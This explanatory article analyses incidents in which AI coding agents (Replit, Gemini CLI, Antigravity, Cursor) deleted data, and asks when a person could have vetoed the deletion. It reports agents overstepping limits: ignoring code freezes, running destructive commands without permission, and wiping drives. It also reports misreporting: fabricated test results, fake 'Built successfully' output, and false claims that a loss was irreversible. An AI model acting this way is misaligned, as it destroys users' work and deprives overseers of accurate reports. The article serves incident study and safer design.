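# AI agents that destroyed data before anyone intervened: what happened and when it could have been stopped

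## What does it take for a person to stop a software agent in time?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and runs actions in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Many agents do software work, such as editing project files, running commands, and managing the servers and databases that the finished product needs. Since 2024, users of several such products have reported that an agent deleted their files, a database or a cloud system before anyone stopped it. Some of these people had left the computer, but others were watching. Whether they could have stopped the agent depends partly on their attention and partly on whether they could react in the seconds before the deletion became final.

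### From text to action

A language model produces only text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a second program, the harness, which finds requests in the model's output, carries them out and returns the results to the model in a loop. Each request is known as a tool call and asks other software to perform one action, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or changing something in a cloud service. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the harness handles file access, runs commands, checks permissions and runs the loop, according to the company's documentation. The model's text has no effect until the harness acts on it, so anything that stops an action has to work on the harness or on the systems that receive its requests.

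Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats this until the task is complete. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the request "fix the failing tests" might set off six steps: the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. The model picks each later step based on the output before it, so misreading an error message at step two can change which files it edits at step five. One session can chain dozens of these steps. Even the person who wrote the request cannot tell from it which commands will follow, because the model has not chosen them yet.

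An agent usually has no account of its own on the computer. It runs in the user's terminal, the window for typed commands, and can issue "any command you could run", as Anthropic's guide puts it. The operating system checks the rights of the account, which are the same whether the user or the agent issued the command. Remote systems work in much the same way, except that they check a password, key or token. Each of these credentials has a scope, the set of systems and operations it allows. If a project folder contains a token that permits its holder to delete the production database (the live one that real users depend on, rather than a copy for development or testing), an agent working in that folder can delete the database, even if its task was to change the colour of a button. Reading the token doesn't necessarily trigger an alarm. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent may by default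 read a project's `.env` file, where developers commonly keep their secrets, and send the credentials to the service they belong to.

### Approval prompts and the settings that remove them

The harness can show an approval prompt, which pauses the agent before a tool call runs and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If the user has started Claude Code from a script, with no one there to answer, it by default refuses any call that needs approval.

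An auto-approve mode is a setting that lets an agent take some or all actions without asking the user. Products have given it names such as Turbo and YOLO. Despite its name, Claude Code's "accept edits" mode also lets the agent run `rm`, the standard command for deleting files on macOS and Linux, anywhere inside the project folder without asking. Claude Code's "bypass permissions" mode runs nearly every tool call without asking. Rules the user has written in advance to forbid an action still apply in that mode because, according to Anthropic, the harness checks them before it checks the mode.

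Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode between these two. A second model, called the classifier, reviews most risky actions in place of the user and blocks some of them. Its default block list includes mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to the structure of production databases, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes the cloud systems a project has set up. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety". The list also doesn't show what protections people had in 2024 and 2025, because they used other products or older versions.

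Users often tell the agent in the chat what it must not do, but in a plain agent loop the harness doesn't enforce these instructions. They are just more text for the model to process. Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction like "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But it looks for the instruction in the transcript at every check, so the instruction can be lost when a long session no longer fits in the model's context window and the software condenses it into a summary. Anthropic tells users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

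### The condition for a successful veto

A veto is a person's refusal or interruption that prevents an action from taking final effect. The veto window is the time between the moment when a person could first see the action coming and the moment when its effect is final. A person's response time has three parts, and a veto succeeds only if they fit into the window:

time to notice + time to understand and decide + time to act < veto window

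The window for intervening opens when a person can see the action, which may be well after the model produced it. If the harness displays each command only as it runs, the window is no longer than the time the effect takes to become final. The window closes when nobody can reverse the effect any more, which may be long after the command has finished.

The times needed to notice, understand and act also differ. Someone at lunch may take an hour to notice, which makes the other two negligible. Acting usually takes a keystroke. The time to understand depends on how clear the command is. For example, `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes whatever folder the name VAR stands for at that moment. Claude Code's classifier blocks such a deletion if the conversation does not show what VAR stands for, because it cannot tell what the command would delete. A person reading the same line cannot tell either without looking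 up the value, which takes longer than eight or ten seconds.

In an invented example, an agent issues a command that deletes a customer database, and the deletion is final half a second later. A quick developer who is already watching the screen takes three seconds to notice the command, four to understand it and decide what to do, and one to press the key. That is eight seconds, sixteen times too long. Even a developer who did all this in two seconds would be four times too slow, so telling people to watch more closely would not prevent this deletion.

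If an approval prompt precedes the same deletion, the command appears on the screen but does not run until the developer approves it. The window for stopping it stays open until the developer answers, whether that takes eight seconds or eight hours, and the agent is idle in the meantime. But a developer who presses "approve" out of habit after one second closes the window before the four seconds of understanding have begun. How often people do refuse is an empirical question.

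A person can veto an action in progress only if it lasts long enough for them to react. If the agent in the example instead deleted 6,000 files at 100 a second, the command would take a minute, and a developer who stopped it after eight seconds would lose 800 files and keep 5,200. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call at once, but a typed message waits in a queue until the running calls have finished, so a developer who typed "stop" and pressed Enter would lose all 6,000. Cancelling may not help with remote systems, because a cloud service that has accepted a deletion request can carry on after the command that sent it has stopped on the developer's machine.

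The last chance to veto a deletion is during an undo period, a fixed time afterward when someone can still reverse it. If a database service hides a deleted database at once but erases it only after 48 hours, the developer's eight seconds are a tiny fraction of the window. The developer could sleep for eight hours, discover the loss in the morning and still have 40 hours to reverse it. But if the deletion happens as the developer leaves at six on Friday evening, returning at nine on Monday morning is 15 hours too late. An undo period also doesn't prevent the outage before the database is restored, during which customers cannot use the product. Actual undo periods vary a good deal, and some services have none.

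Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, and the user can go back by pressing Esc twice. Anthropic notes that this covers only changes to files, not to databases, deployments or other remote systems. For those, the user has to rely on the permission settings to block an action before it happens.

### An older idea: a restricted time to veto

Engineers thought about this arrangement long before there were language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely steered underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built on that scale. At its sixth level the computer "allows the human a restricted time to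 veto before automatic execution"; at the fifth, it acts only if the person approves. If the person does nothing, the computer holds off at the fifth level and goes ahead at the sixth. The sixth level therefore gives a person real control only if the restricted time is longer than the human response time, and its wording sets no minimum. That was a reasonable assumption for much of the machinery this field studied, because in a power station or a chemical plant many minutes or hours can pass before a control action has had most of its effect. With a command that finishes in half a second, the sixth level is in practice the same as the seventh, at which the computer acts and then informs the person. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who reprints the scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), has a different objection to it. A single line from human control to automation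 implies that more of one means less of the other, whereas he thinks designers should aim for a high degree of both. The 48-hour undo period in the invented example illustrates his point fairly well, because the agent runs without supervision and the person can still take the deletion back.

### When a deletion is irreversible

Files that an agent deletes usually skip the recycle bin, so they are harder to recover than most people expect. The bin belongs to the graphical desktop, where the file manager moves a deleted file into a special folder and its contents stay intact until the user empties the bin. Agents mostly work through the shell, whose commands are text and so suit a language model. The usual shell commands for deletion (`rm` on macOS and Linux, `del` and `rmdir` on Windows) remove the file's entry from the file system directly. Programmers rely on this, because scripts delete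 large amounts of temporary data that would otherwise fill the disk. Recovery software can sometimes retrieve the contents before the system reuses the space, but modern solid-state drives often clear freed space within a short time, so recovery is unreliable.

An action is strictly irreversible if nobody can undo it, including the service provider. For a deletion, that depends on which other copies exist and who can reach them, not on the command alone. If a developer has uploaded the latest version of a project to a shared repository, any colleague can restore the folder that an agent wiped, and only the work since the upload is lost. A nightly database backup limits the loss to a day at most, provided that the agent's credentials can't reach it. If the same token can delete both the database and its backups, or if the service deletes the backups along with the database, they offer no protection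 against an agent deleting the database.

Cloud providers may also hold internal snapshots that customers don't know about and only the provider's staff can restore. A developer who finds an empty dashboard will reasonably report that the data is gone for good. If an engineer at the provider recovers it two days later, the deletion only looked irreversible, and the veto window was still open when the developer gave up.

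## How did Replit's agent delete a live database during a code freeze?

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin spent nine days building a web application with the AI agent of Replit, a service for writing, running and publishing software in a browser. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community and events business for people who sell software by subscription, and isn't a programmer. He typed what he wanted into a chat, the agent wrote the code, and he tested the result by clicking through it, which users call vibe coding. On the night of 17 July, or early the next morning, he found the application's database empty. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which the software must not change, but the agent wrote in the chat that it had deleted the data anyway and that nobody could recover the data. By 19 July Lemkin had restored the database with a function built into Replit.

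Most of what outsiders know comes from Lemkin's posts on X and his screenshots of the chat. The news site The Register quoted many of them in a report that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, reprinted as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out, so parts of the timeline are inference.

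### The first eight days

Rebholz (2025), in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, went through the posts day by day and dated the start to 10 July. On 12 July, Lemkin blogged that he had built a prototype in a few hours. He was delighted with it but was already spending about 80% of his time on testing.

The first trouble with the database came on 13 July, four days before the deletion. According to Rebholz, the agent had begun adding invented people to the database and had overwritten it "without asking". Gil, in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, also puts the overwriting on the fourth day. This was probably the best moment to prevent what followed, because Lemkin had days rather than seconds to react and the agent had just shown that it could replace his data unprompted. A copy of the records outside Replit would have made any later deletion harmless. But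 Lemkin thought the problem was mainly in the code, and from 15 July he tried to isolate each day's changes to keep the progress he had made.

On 16 July, after fabricating test results, the agent described its own behaviour in a message as "lazy and deceptive". Around the same time, Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and expected to spend about $8,000 a month. On 17 July he complained that the agent had covered up faults all day with fake data and fake reports. He still ended the day in a fairly positive mood, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

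### The night of 17 July

*Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, from Geeks Around Globe, reproduces the first post in Lemkin's thread about the loss, which begins "Vibe Coding Day 9" and is dated 18 July. In it, he wrote that he had got up early the day before, eager to continue although Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes", and had rewritten the core pages by the end of the day. Then the agent deleted the database. The deletion therefore happened late on 17 July, or after midnight if he counted the early hours as part of the 17th. Rebholz also reports that Lemkin worked into the early hours before he found the database empty.

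Other accounts differ by a day. Gil puts the deletion on day 8, Tom's Hardware puts its discovery on day 9, and The Register's order of events points to 18 July. Time zones may account for some of this. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* places Lemkin's investment fund in Palo Alto, California, and a post sent from there after 4 p.m. is dated the next day in London. The dates given for Lemkin's "Day 7" post also differ by a day. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* dates it to 16 July, which fits a start on 10 July, while The Register dates it to 17 July. None of the posts the press quoted from Lemkin or Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, gives a clock time for the deletion.

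The evidence is mixed on whether Lemkin was at the keyboard when the database was deleted. Three accounts suggest he was away. In one post he asked whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". The agent wrote that the system had worked when he last logged in and that something had cleared the data since. Fast Company, which interviewed Masad, reported that Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and then returned to find the records gone; the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes the passage.

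But in another message, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that Lemkin had immediately typed "No" and "Stop" and objected that it had not even asked. It added, "But it was already too late." A language model can invent such details, but Lemkin could check this account of his own words by scrolling up in the same chat, and he published the screenshot as evidence against Replit. The message is therefore better evidence than the agent's statements about its own motives.

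The two sets of evidence fit together if Lemkin stopped working, came back later that night, and was in the chat when the agent ran the command. In that case he was watching and tried to veto it, but failed because he learned of the command only once it was running or had already finished. Nobody outside Replit can say how many more seconds he would have needed to stop it. The only published statement about speed is the agent's own claim that it destroyed months of work "in seconds". That claim is unreliable, since Lemkin had started the project only about a week earlier.

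### What a database push does

In its message, the agent gave the command as `npm run db:push`. `npm` is a standard tool for JavaScript projects, and `db:push` is a shortcut that each project defines for itself. The agent also mentioned Drizzle, a toolkit for describing a database in code, and in Drizzle projects the shortcut commonly stands for `drizzle-kit push`. According to documentation hosted on Mintlify, this command applies the project's schema directly to the database and is recommended only for development. For production, the documentation recommends migrations, which are files that record each change so that people can check and track it.

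A schema describes a database's tables and their columns but contains none of the rows, so the tool can use it to create a table but not to fill one. This is why a push can destroy data without any command that mentions deleting records. When an existing table does not match the schema, the tool can make it match by dropping the table, which deletes it and all its data, and creating an empty one with the right columns. In the forum thread *Drizzle + Turso Migration Problem*, a programmer using a different database service reported that `db:push` was trying to create his existing tables again, and he feared that this would wipe his data. The agent gave a similar account, according to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, stating that the command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones.

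Taken literally, the agent's explanation in the same set of messages doesn't fit with the push as the cause. The agent said it ran the command because the database already appeared empty, and thought the command was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". But a push can't empty tables that are already empty, and if the tool finds no difference between schema and database, it has nothing to apply. Perhaps an earlier query had come back empty for some other reason, such as a wrong table name, and the rows were still there when the push ran. Or perhaps something else had already emptied the tables, during or after Lemkin's previous session, and the agent blamed the wrong command. The agent's statement that it "panicked" doesn't help to decide between these possibilities.

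Masad confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He didn't confirm which command did it, at least in the passages the press quoted, and he promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so he may not have known yet. The push is the most likely cause, but only the logs could confirm this. The cause affects whether Lemkin could have vetoed the deletion. If the tables were empty before he returned, his "Stop" came far too late, however fast the push ran, and he had never seen the action that deleted the data.

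A development command could reach the live data because there was no separate development database. Drizzle's tools take their connection from one configuration file, as the online React SaaS Course explains, and change whatever database that file names. Replit acknowledged on its blog, in a passage quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, that its apps had until then "used a single database for both development and live customer data". Lemkin's company wrote afterwards on the SaaStr website that it had never imagined that the preview and development versions would share one database. A non-programmer could easily miss this. On most platforms that professionals use, publishing an application means setting up a second database, or at least deciding not to.

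SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, figures that match the agent's messages and probably come from them. Accounts differ on how "live" the data was. The agent wrote that business operations were "completely down" and users were locked out, and when Lemkin asked for a score, it rated the damage at 95 out of 100. But Digital IT News' *A Vibe-coding Experiment Gone Wrong* reports that Lemkin said the app was full of data but not live, and The Stack thought "production" was a rather grand word for a pet project. It was the production database in the sense that the application had no other, but it's doubtful that any customers were relying on it that night.

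### Why the freeze did not hold

Software teams usually enforce a code freeze with permissions. For example, an online shop may set its code repository to reject every change in the week before Christmas. A developer who forgets the freeze then gets an error message, and the shop keeps running.

Lemkin declared the freeze in written instructions, some in the chat and some in `replit.md`, a project file from which the agent takes standing instructions. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes two of them: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and "always show ALL proposed changes before implementing". Such instructions may well make a forbidden command less likely, but the agent still had the same tools and database connection as before the freeze. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on how to reconstruct losses that AI systems cause,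 discusses the case and concludes that if an agent can reach production data during development work, nothing technically enforces the limits on what it may do.

The rule about showing proposed changes was in effect an approval prompt written in prose. If software had enforced it, Lemkin's "No" would have arrived in time. On the scale of automation described earlier, he had asked for the fifth level, where the agent needs approval before it acts, and got something nearer the seventh, where it acts first and gives notice afterwards. He could not tell from the rule's wording whether anything enforced it.

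It would have been hard for him to enforce the freeze himself. Replit's guide for older applications shows that the database's address was stored among a project's secrets, so deleting it would presumably have cut off the agent's access. But the application used the same address and would have lost access to its data too. He also had no planning mode, which would have let him discuss the project with the agent without it being able to change anything, because Replit announced that feature only after the incident. The only dependable way for him to enforce the freeze was to stop sending the agent messages, which he didn't want to do because he was still working on the app.

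On 17 July Lemkin and the agent rewrote core pages of the application, and by his account the agent kept ignoring code freezes that same day, so the freezes must have covered only some periods or some parts of the project. A locked repository rejects changes, but a model has to infer from the conversation whether a freeze is still in force and whether the latest request lifts it. Lemkin was clear that he had given no permission, and the agent said the same, though mostly in answer to leading questions such as whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". Without the prompts, nobody else can check whether his last request before the deletion was ambiguous.

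### The eleven warnings in capitals

Retellings often add that Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to touch the database. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, for instance, the agent ignored eleven "don't touch prod" commands and then wiped the data. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025), an academic account, instead links the eleven repetitions to the agent's disregard of instructions in general.

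Lemkin's line "I explicitly told it eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this" comes from a video he posted on LinkedIn. The Register describes the video as covering "other errors" by Replit, including a database of 4,000 fictional people, so in its report "this" most naturally means inventing people. SaaStr's own account instead links the warnings to unauthorised code changes during freezes, and CPO Magazine reports that he ordered a freeze at least a dozen times. Lemkin may well have used capitals for both complaints. But neither The Register's quotation nor SaaStr's account links the eleven warnings to the deletion of the database, so the popular version, in which he told the agent eleven times not to delete it, overstates how specific his instructions were. He had demonstrably forbidden any change without permission, which covers a deletion but doesn't mention one.

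*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* suggests that the 4,000 invented records were part of the same incident and masked the deletion. The dates count against this. Rebholz reports that the agent added fake people to the database on 13 July, when the real records were still there. Besides, Lemkin discovered the deletion because the database was empty, and it would not have looked empty if the agent had just filled it with 4,000 people to hide the loss.

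### The rollback that was supposed to be impossible

Lemkin asked whether he could roll the database back. The agent answered that the deletion was irreversible, because the command had replaced the old tables with empty ones, and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin believed it and, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it*, posted that there was "No ability to rollback" and that he would never trust Replit again.

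Part of the trouble was that the agent's answer was plausible, since a database normally has no command to restore a dropped table once the change has taken effect. But Replit also saved checkpoints, earlier states of the whole project, and its quick-start guide explained that rolling back to one reverted "any database changes" as well as the code. The Stack, which found the passage, suggested that Lemkin could simply have read the manual. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents. If so, the model would have had to answer from general knowledge about databases, and its answer is roughly what one would expect from that.

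On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) and the software writer Vanlightly both say he did it himself, against the agent's advice. The deletion had looked irreversible, but he could still reverse it for at least a day. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) attributes the rescue to a layer that the agent could not reach. Here that layer was Replit's checkpoints, which survived even though the agent claimed to have destroyed every version.

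The rollback was the only veto that succeeded, and the only one for which Lemkin had hours rather than seconds. It nearly failed because he believed there was nothing left to do. A rollback discards everything that came after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Had Lemkin accepted the agent's answer and spent a week collecting 1,200 contacts again by hand, he would have had to choose between the old records and that week's work. He told Fortune that he now knew better than to rely on the agent's word: "I would have challenged that". Hackaday and Analytics India Magazine both reported that the deletion could not be reversed, so some readers never learned that it could.

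Development and production shared a database, which exposed the live data to the agent but probably also helped save it. Replit's guide described the rollback as affecting the development environment, which in July 2025 included the live records. Replit now keeps the databases separate, so its checkpoint rollback no longer affects production data, which has its own recovery system.

### The freeze of 20 July

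Lemkin returned to the project on 19 July with less enthusiasm and complained that Replit did not cleanly separate preview, staging (a rehearsal copy) and production. The next day he tried again to have the agent freeze the code, failed, and posted that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze in vibe coding apps like Replit". He added that the agent violated the freeze again seconds after that post, in their first exchange of the day. He reported no lost data this time.

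More vigilance would not have helped Lemkin, because nothing required the agent to wait for him. When the fault recurred on 20 July, he was at the screen, had just lost and recovered a database, and was writing publicly about the same fault, so tiredness or misplaced trust was a less plausible explanation than it had been two days earlier. He later found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run even a unit test, an automatic check of one small piece of code, without deleting a database.

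Masad replied publicly the same day. He called the deletion "Unacceptable", offered a refund, and announced the planning mode and separate databases for development and production. Lemkin called the improvements "mega" and kept using Replit, but Lemkin's company thought the planning mode would not truly enforce a code freeze.

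## How did Gemini CLI and other agents erase users' files?

On 21 July 2025, two days after Lemkin got his database back, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to reorganise a folder, and afterwards neither he nor the agent could find the files. Like Lemkin, he wrongly concluded that the agent had destroyed his work for good. Every command in the session looked harmless. Other users have since reported a different kind of accident, in which a single badly formed command, intended to delete one folder, emptied most of a drive.

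When an agent runs a series of commands, a person watching could step in between them but would see no reason to. A sweeping command would alarm most people who read it, but without an approval prompt they can stop it only while it is running.

### Gupta's session, command by command

Commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, quoted much of the session while discussing Gupta's blog post, and the site frontpage has a copy of the discussion. Gupta was working in a test folder on his Windows desktop. He told the agent to rename the folder "AI CLI experiments" and move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". He didn't say whether the second folder should be inside the first or beside it.

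The agent tried to rename the folder it was in and reported that it couldn't. The report was probably correct, because Windows generally refuses to rename a folder while a program is working in it. The agent then ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The two dots stand for the folder one level up, so the command should have created the new folder on the desktop, next to the old one.

The agent then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. When it listed the old folder again, only subfolders remained. One commenter explained that `move *` moves files but not folders. The agent moved the subfolders one at a time. The old folder was emptying, as Gupta had asked, so anyone watching would have thought the job was going well.

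Gupta noticed the problem when the new folder wasn't on his desktop, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, a summary of a Mashable report. The agent looked for the files and found nothing. It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves, which it had misread as successful, had sent the files "to an unknown location". It called this an "unacceptable, irreversible failure".

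### How three moves could leave one file

Gupta published an explanation of what had gone wrong. He said he had worked it out with the help of AI and knew almost nothing about how the Windows commands behave. The explanation relies on the fact that `move` can also rename files. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file in it. If nothing with that name exists, it can rename the file to that name.

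Suppose the old folder holds `notes.txt`, `budget.txt` and `plan.txt`, and the new folder does not exist. Moving `notes.txt` to `..\anuraag_xyz project` produces no error. The file is now on the desktop, renamed `anuraag_xyz project`, without an extension. Moving `budget.txt` to the same destination replaces that file, so the notes are lost. Moving `plan.txt` then replaces the budget. Only the plan survives, under the wrong name. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats this version, in which the moves "overwrote all but one file".

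Several commenters on frontpage doubted that Windows behaves this way. Gupta had cited Microsoft's documentation of `move`, but three people who followed the link found no such description there. Two others said that a wildcard move to a missing folder stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", which would leave all three files in the example in the old folder. Another said that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. No files would be lost in either case.

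The files could still have been overwritten if the agent had moved them individually. But `move` normally asks before it replaces an existing file, and one commenter tried it and got the prompt. The exception is a command run from a batch file, which is a stored list of commands, and one commenter thought the agent might work that way. Even so, the agent had moved the files with a single wildcard command, not one by one. Also, if the explanation were correct, the surviving file should have been on the desktop under the name `anuraag_xyz project`, but two commenters noted that nobody had seen it.

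### Where the files were

The last comment in the thread quotes a message Gupta later posted on GitHub, where Google publishes Gemini CLI's code and collects bug reports. In it he apologised and wrote, "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." The quotation is second-hand, but the comment links to the message, and people rarely invent a retraction that weakens their own side of the story. Gupta blamed the agent's replies and the later analysis by Gemini and Claude for sending him "down a bad rabbit hole". He still thought the bug was valid, though much less severe.

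Why the files landed there isn't clear. Before the retraction appeared in the thread, one commenter guessed that `mkdir` had worked but that the two dots led somewhere unexpected, because the agent's shell was not running where it seemed to be. That guess fits reasonably well with where Gupta found the files, and with the commenters' point that a wildcard move to a missing folder would have left the files where they were. More likely, then, the command succeeded in the wrong place and the agent later declared it a failure. If so, the lesson most retellings draw is backwards, because they describe a failed command that the agent took for a success.

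Gupta could have dragged the files back that evening or a month later, because a move within one drive leaves their contents untouched. The main threat to his files was the agent's message that the loss was irreversible, which gave him a reason to stop looking. Lemkin had received much the same message a few days earlier. The AI Incident Database still describes Gupta's files as permanently deleted.

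The database links to a purported record of the whole session, but neither its entry nor the discussion establishes which commands Gemini CLI asked Gupta to approve. A prompt probably wouldn't have changed much. Gupta had just asked for the files to go to "anuraag_xyz project", and would have had good reason to approve a command that moved all files to `anuraag_xyz project`. To refuse, Gupta would have had to suspect that the preceding `mkdir` had failed, even though it had printed no error.

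### Reading back after every write

Gupta proposed that after each command that changes the disk, an agent should read the disk to confirm the change before doing anything else.

In the three-file example, a check straight after `mkdir` would show that the new folder doesn't exist, and the agent would stop with every file still in place. If it checked only after moving `notes.txt`, it would find a file where it expected a folder, but the notes would still be intact under the wrong name. After the second move they would be gone. The agent can check between moves only if they are separate commands. `move *` makes all three moves in one command, so only the check after `mkdir` would come in time.

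A simpler check already exists, because programs return a number when they finish, and zero conventionally means success. One commenter on frontpage was puzzled that the agent hadn't relied on this. In most shells, joining two commands with `&&` runs the second only if the first returned zero. If the agent had joined the commands this way and `mkdir` had really failed, `move` would never have started. Ending the destination with a backslash would also help, because it marks the name as a folder. When a commenter tried this with a missing folder, Windows reported that it couldn't find the path and moved nothing.

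None of this helps if `mkdir` created the folder in the wrong place, because the command would still have returned zero. A check through the same shell, using the same `..`, would have followed the same wrong path and found the folder there. Only a check by another route, such as the desktop's full path or a look at the screen, would have shown that the folder was missing. Gemini CLI also told Gupta that it couldn't search elsewhere because it could see only files inside the project folder, although its shell command had just written outside that folder. An agent can't do what Gupta asked for if it can write to places it can't read.

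An agent that reads before it writes can still do damage if the read returns a wrong result. In *grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment with a built-in agent, reported that the agent's search tool returned no results whenever it received a file's full path. The agent concluded that the code it was searching for didn't exist and, according to the user, began "destroying existing code".

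In *Antigravity bug* (2026), another user described clicking "Accept all" on a change that spanned several files. The agent reported that the work was in place and the tests had passed, but the user checked the disk independently and found none of the new files. The agent later wrote that it had treated a shadow copy of the file system as the real one and had made up the test results. Its explanation is weak evidence because it had already given a false report, but the user's own check showed that the files were missing.

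Several people in the Hacker News thread described milder forms of this. One had seen agents that couldn't detect whether a terminal command had failed, or that received its output too shortened to be useful. Another posted a session in which Claude could not get a program to build and ran a command that merely printed "Built successfully". Checking the evidence achieves nothing if the agent that made the change also wrote the evidence. A read-back is most useful when the harness does it from the real disk, regardless of the model's output.

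Agents sometimes catch their own mistakes. One commenter's Claude session deleted a whole source file while trying to remove one unused function. The next line of its output was "Oops! I made a mistake", and it restored the file. It could do that only because the user had told it to save a version after every command.

### One command for a whole drive

The best-known loss of this kind occurred when Antigravity was new. At the end of November 2025, a user reported that it had wiped his D drive. The user, a photographer who later spoke to The Register, had asked the agent to clear a project's cache, a store of temporary files that a program can rebuild. He had switched on Turbo mode, Antigravity's auto-approve setting. The agent ran the Windows command `rmdir` with the flags `/s` and `/q` on the root of the D drive, the top-level folder that contains everything else. He learned of it when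 the drive was empty, and recovery software didn't bring the files back.

By default, `rmdir` removes only empty folders. The `/s` flag makes it delete a folder and everything inside after Windows asks the user to confirm, and the `/q` ("quiet") flag skips that prompt. Two prompts could have stopped this deletion, but Turbo mode removed Antigravity's and `/q` removed Windows's. Agents have a practical reason to add `/q`, because a command that waits for someone to type "Y" can hang indefinitely when nobody is there. Skipping the prompt is sensible when deleting a cache, but it also removes the last confirmation when the path is wrong.

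It is not known how many seconds the photographer had. Deleting a file removes only its entry, so the time a deletion takes depends on the number of files and hardly at all on their size. Say a drive holds 20,000 photographs and the computer deletes 2,000 a second. The command takes ten seconds, and a person who stops it after eight saves 4,000 pictures. At the same rate, a terabyte of video stored in 250 files of four gigabytes each would be deleted in an eighth of a second. This makes a complaint on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that also has a built-in agent, more plausible. In *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*, a user wrote that the agent had tried to delete one folder and had cleared the entire disk "in a matter of seconds", including a terabyte of work files.

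These calculations overstate a person's chance of stopping the deletion, because they assume the person can see it happening. The quiet flag stops Windows from asking for confirmation, and `rmdir` doesn't list the files it deletes. Someone watching the terminal in Turbo mode would see only the command appear and then finish, so they would have to spot the error in the command itself within the seconds it takes to run.

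### How the path to one folder becomes the root

No user in these cases asked for a drive to be erased, and the agents don't seem to have intended it. Two Cursor users reported that a command meant for one folder targeted the root of the drive instead, and both blamed a single character.

Windows separates folders with backslashes, as in `C:\Users\Anna`, and a backslash alone stands for the root of the current drive. But many programming languages and shells read `\"` as a quotation mark within the text, not the one that ends it. So the meaning of a backslash next to a quotation mark depends on which program is reading the line, and an agent's command may pass through two or three programs before anything runs.

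In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the user reproduced the command word for word. Shortened, it looked like this:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\Users\...\folder\""`

The agent had used `\"` to put a quoted path inside a longer quoted text. That works in the Bash shell on Linux, but PowerShell, the Windows shell that the rest of the line suggests was in use, treats the backslash as an ordinary character. Under PowerShell's rules, the quoted text ends at the second quotation mark, just after the first backslash. This leaves `rmdir /s /q \`, which tells Windows to delete the root of the drive and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The folder's path becomes a second item to delete. The user similarly concluded that the agent had intended to delete one folder and that the fault lay entirely in how it built the command.

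The agent had labelled the command "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", but removing an empty folder doesn't require either of the two flags it used. Plain `rmdir` would have been enough. With the same misplaced quotation mark, it would have refused to delete the root of drive C because the root wasn't empty. The user lost most of their installed programs and had to reinstall Windows. In its reasoning, which the user copied out in the original Chinese, the agent noted that a quoting problem had deleted the root of drive C, then said that the move had been successful.

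The label could also have kept a person from vetoing the command. Most people shown both would have read the label, a plain phrase about an empty folder, and not the command, a line full of slashes and quotation marks. Even a careful programmer could have missed the error, because the command is correct by the rules of another shell.

The other report, *Agent Shell*, describes a quoted path that ended in a backslash, like `"D:\path\folder\"`. The command treated the last backslash and the closing quotation mark as one character, misread the path, and deleted files across the drive. A trailing backslash would have protected Gupta's `move`, but his folder's name contained a space, so it also needed quotation marks. An agent that followed the advice to add the backslash would have ended its command with the same two characters. That might have been harmless, since a move that goes wrong usually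 leaves the files somewhere. But it's hard to write a safe rule about a character that different programs read differently.

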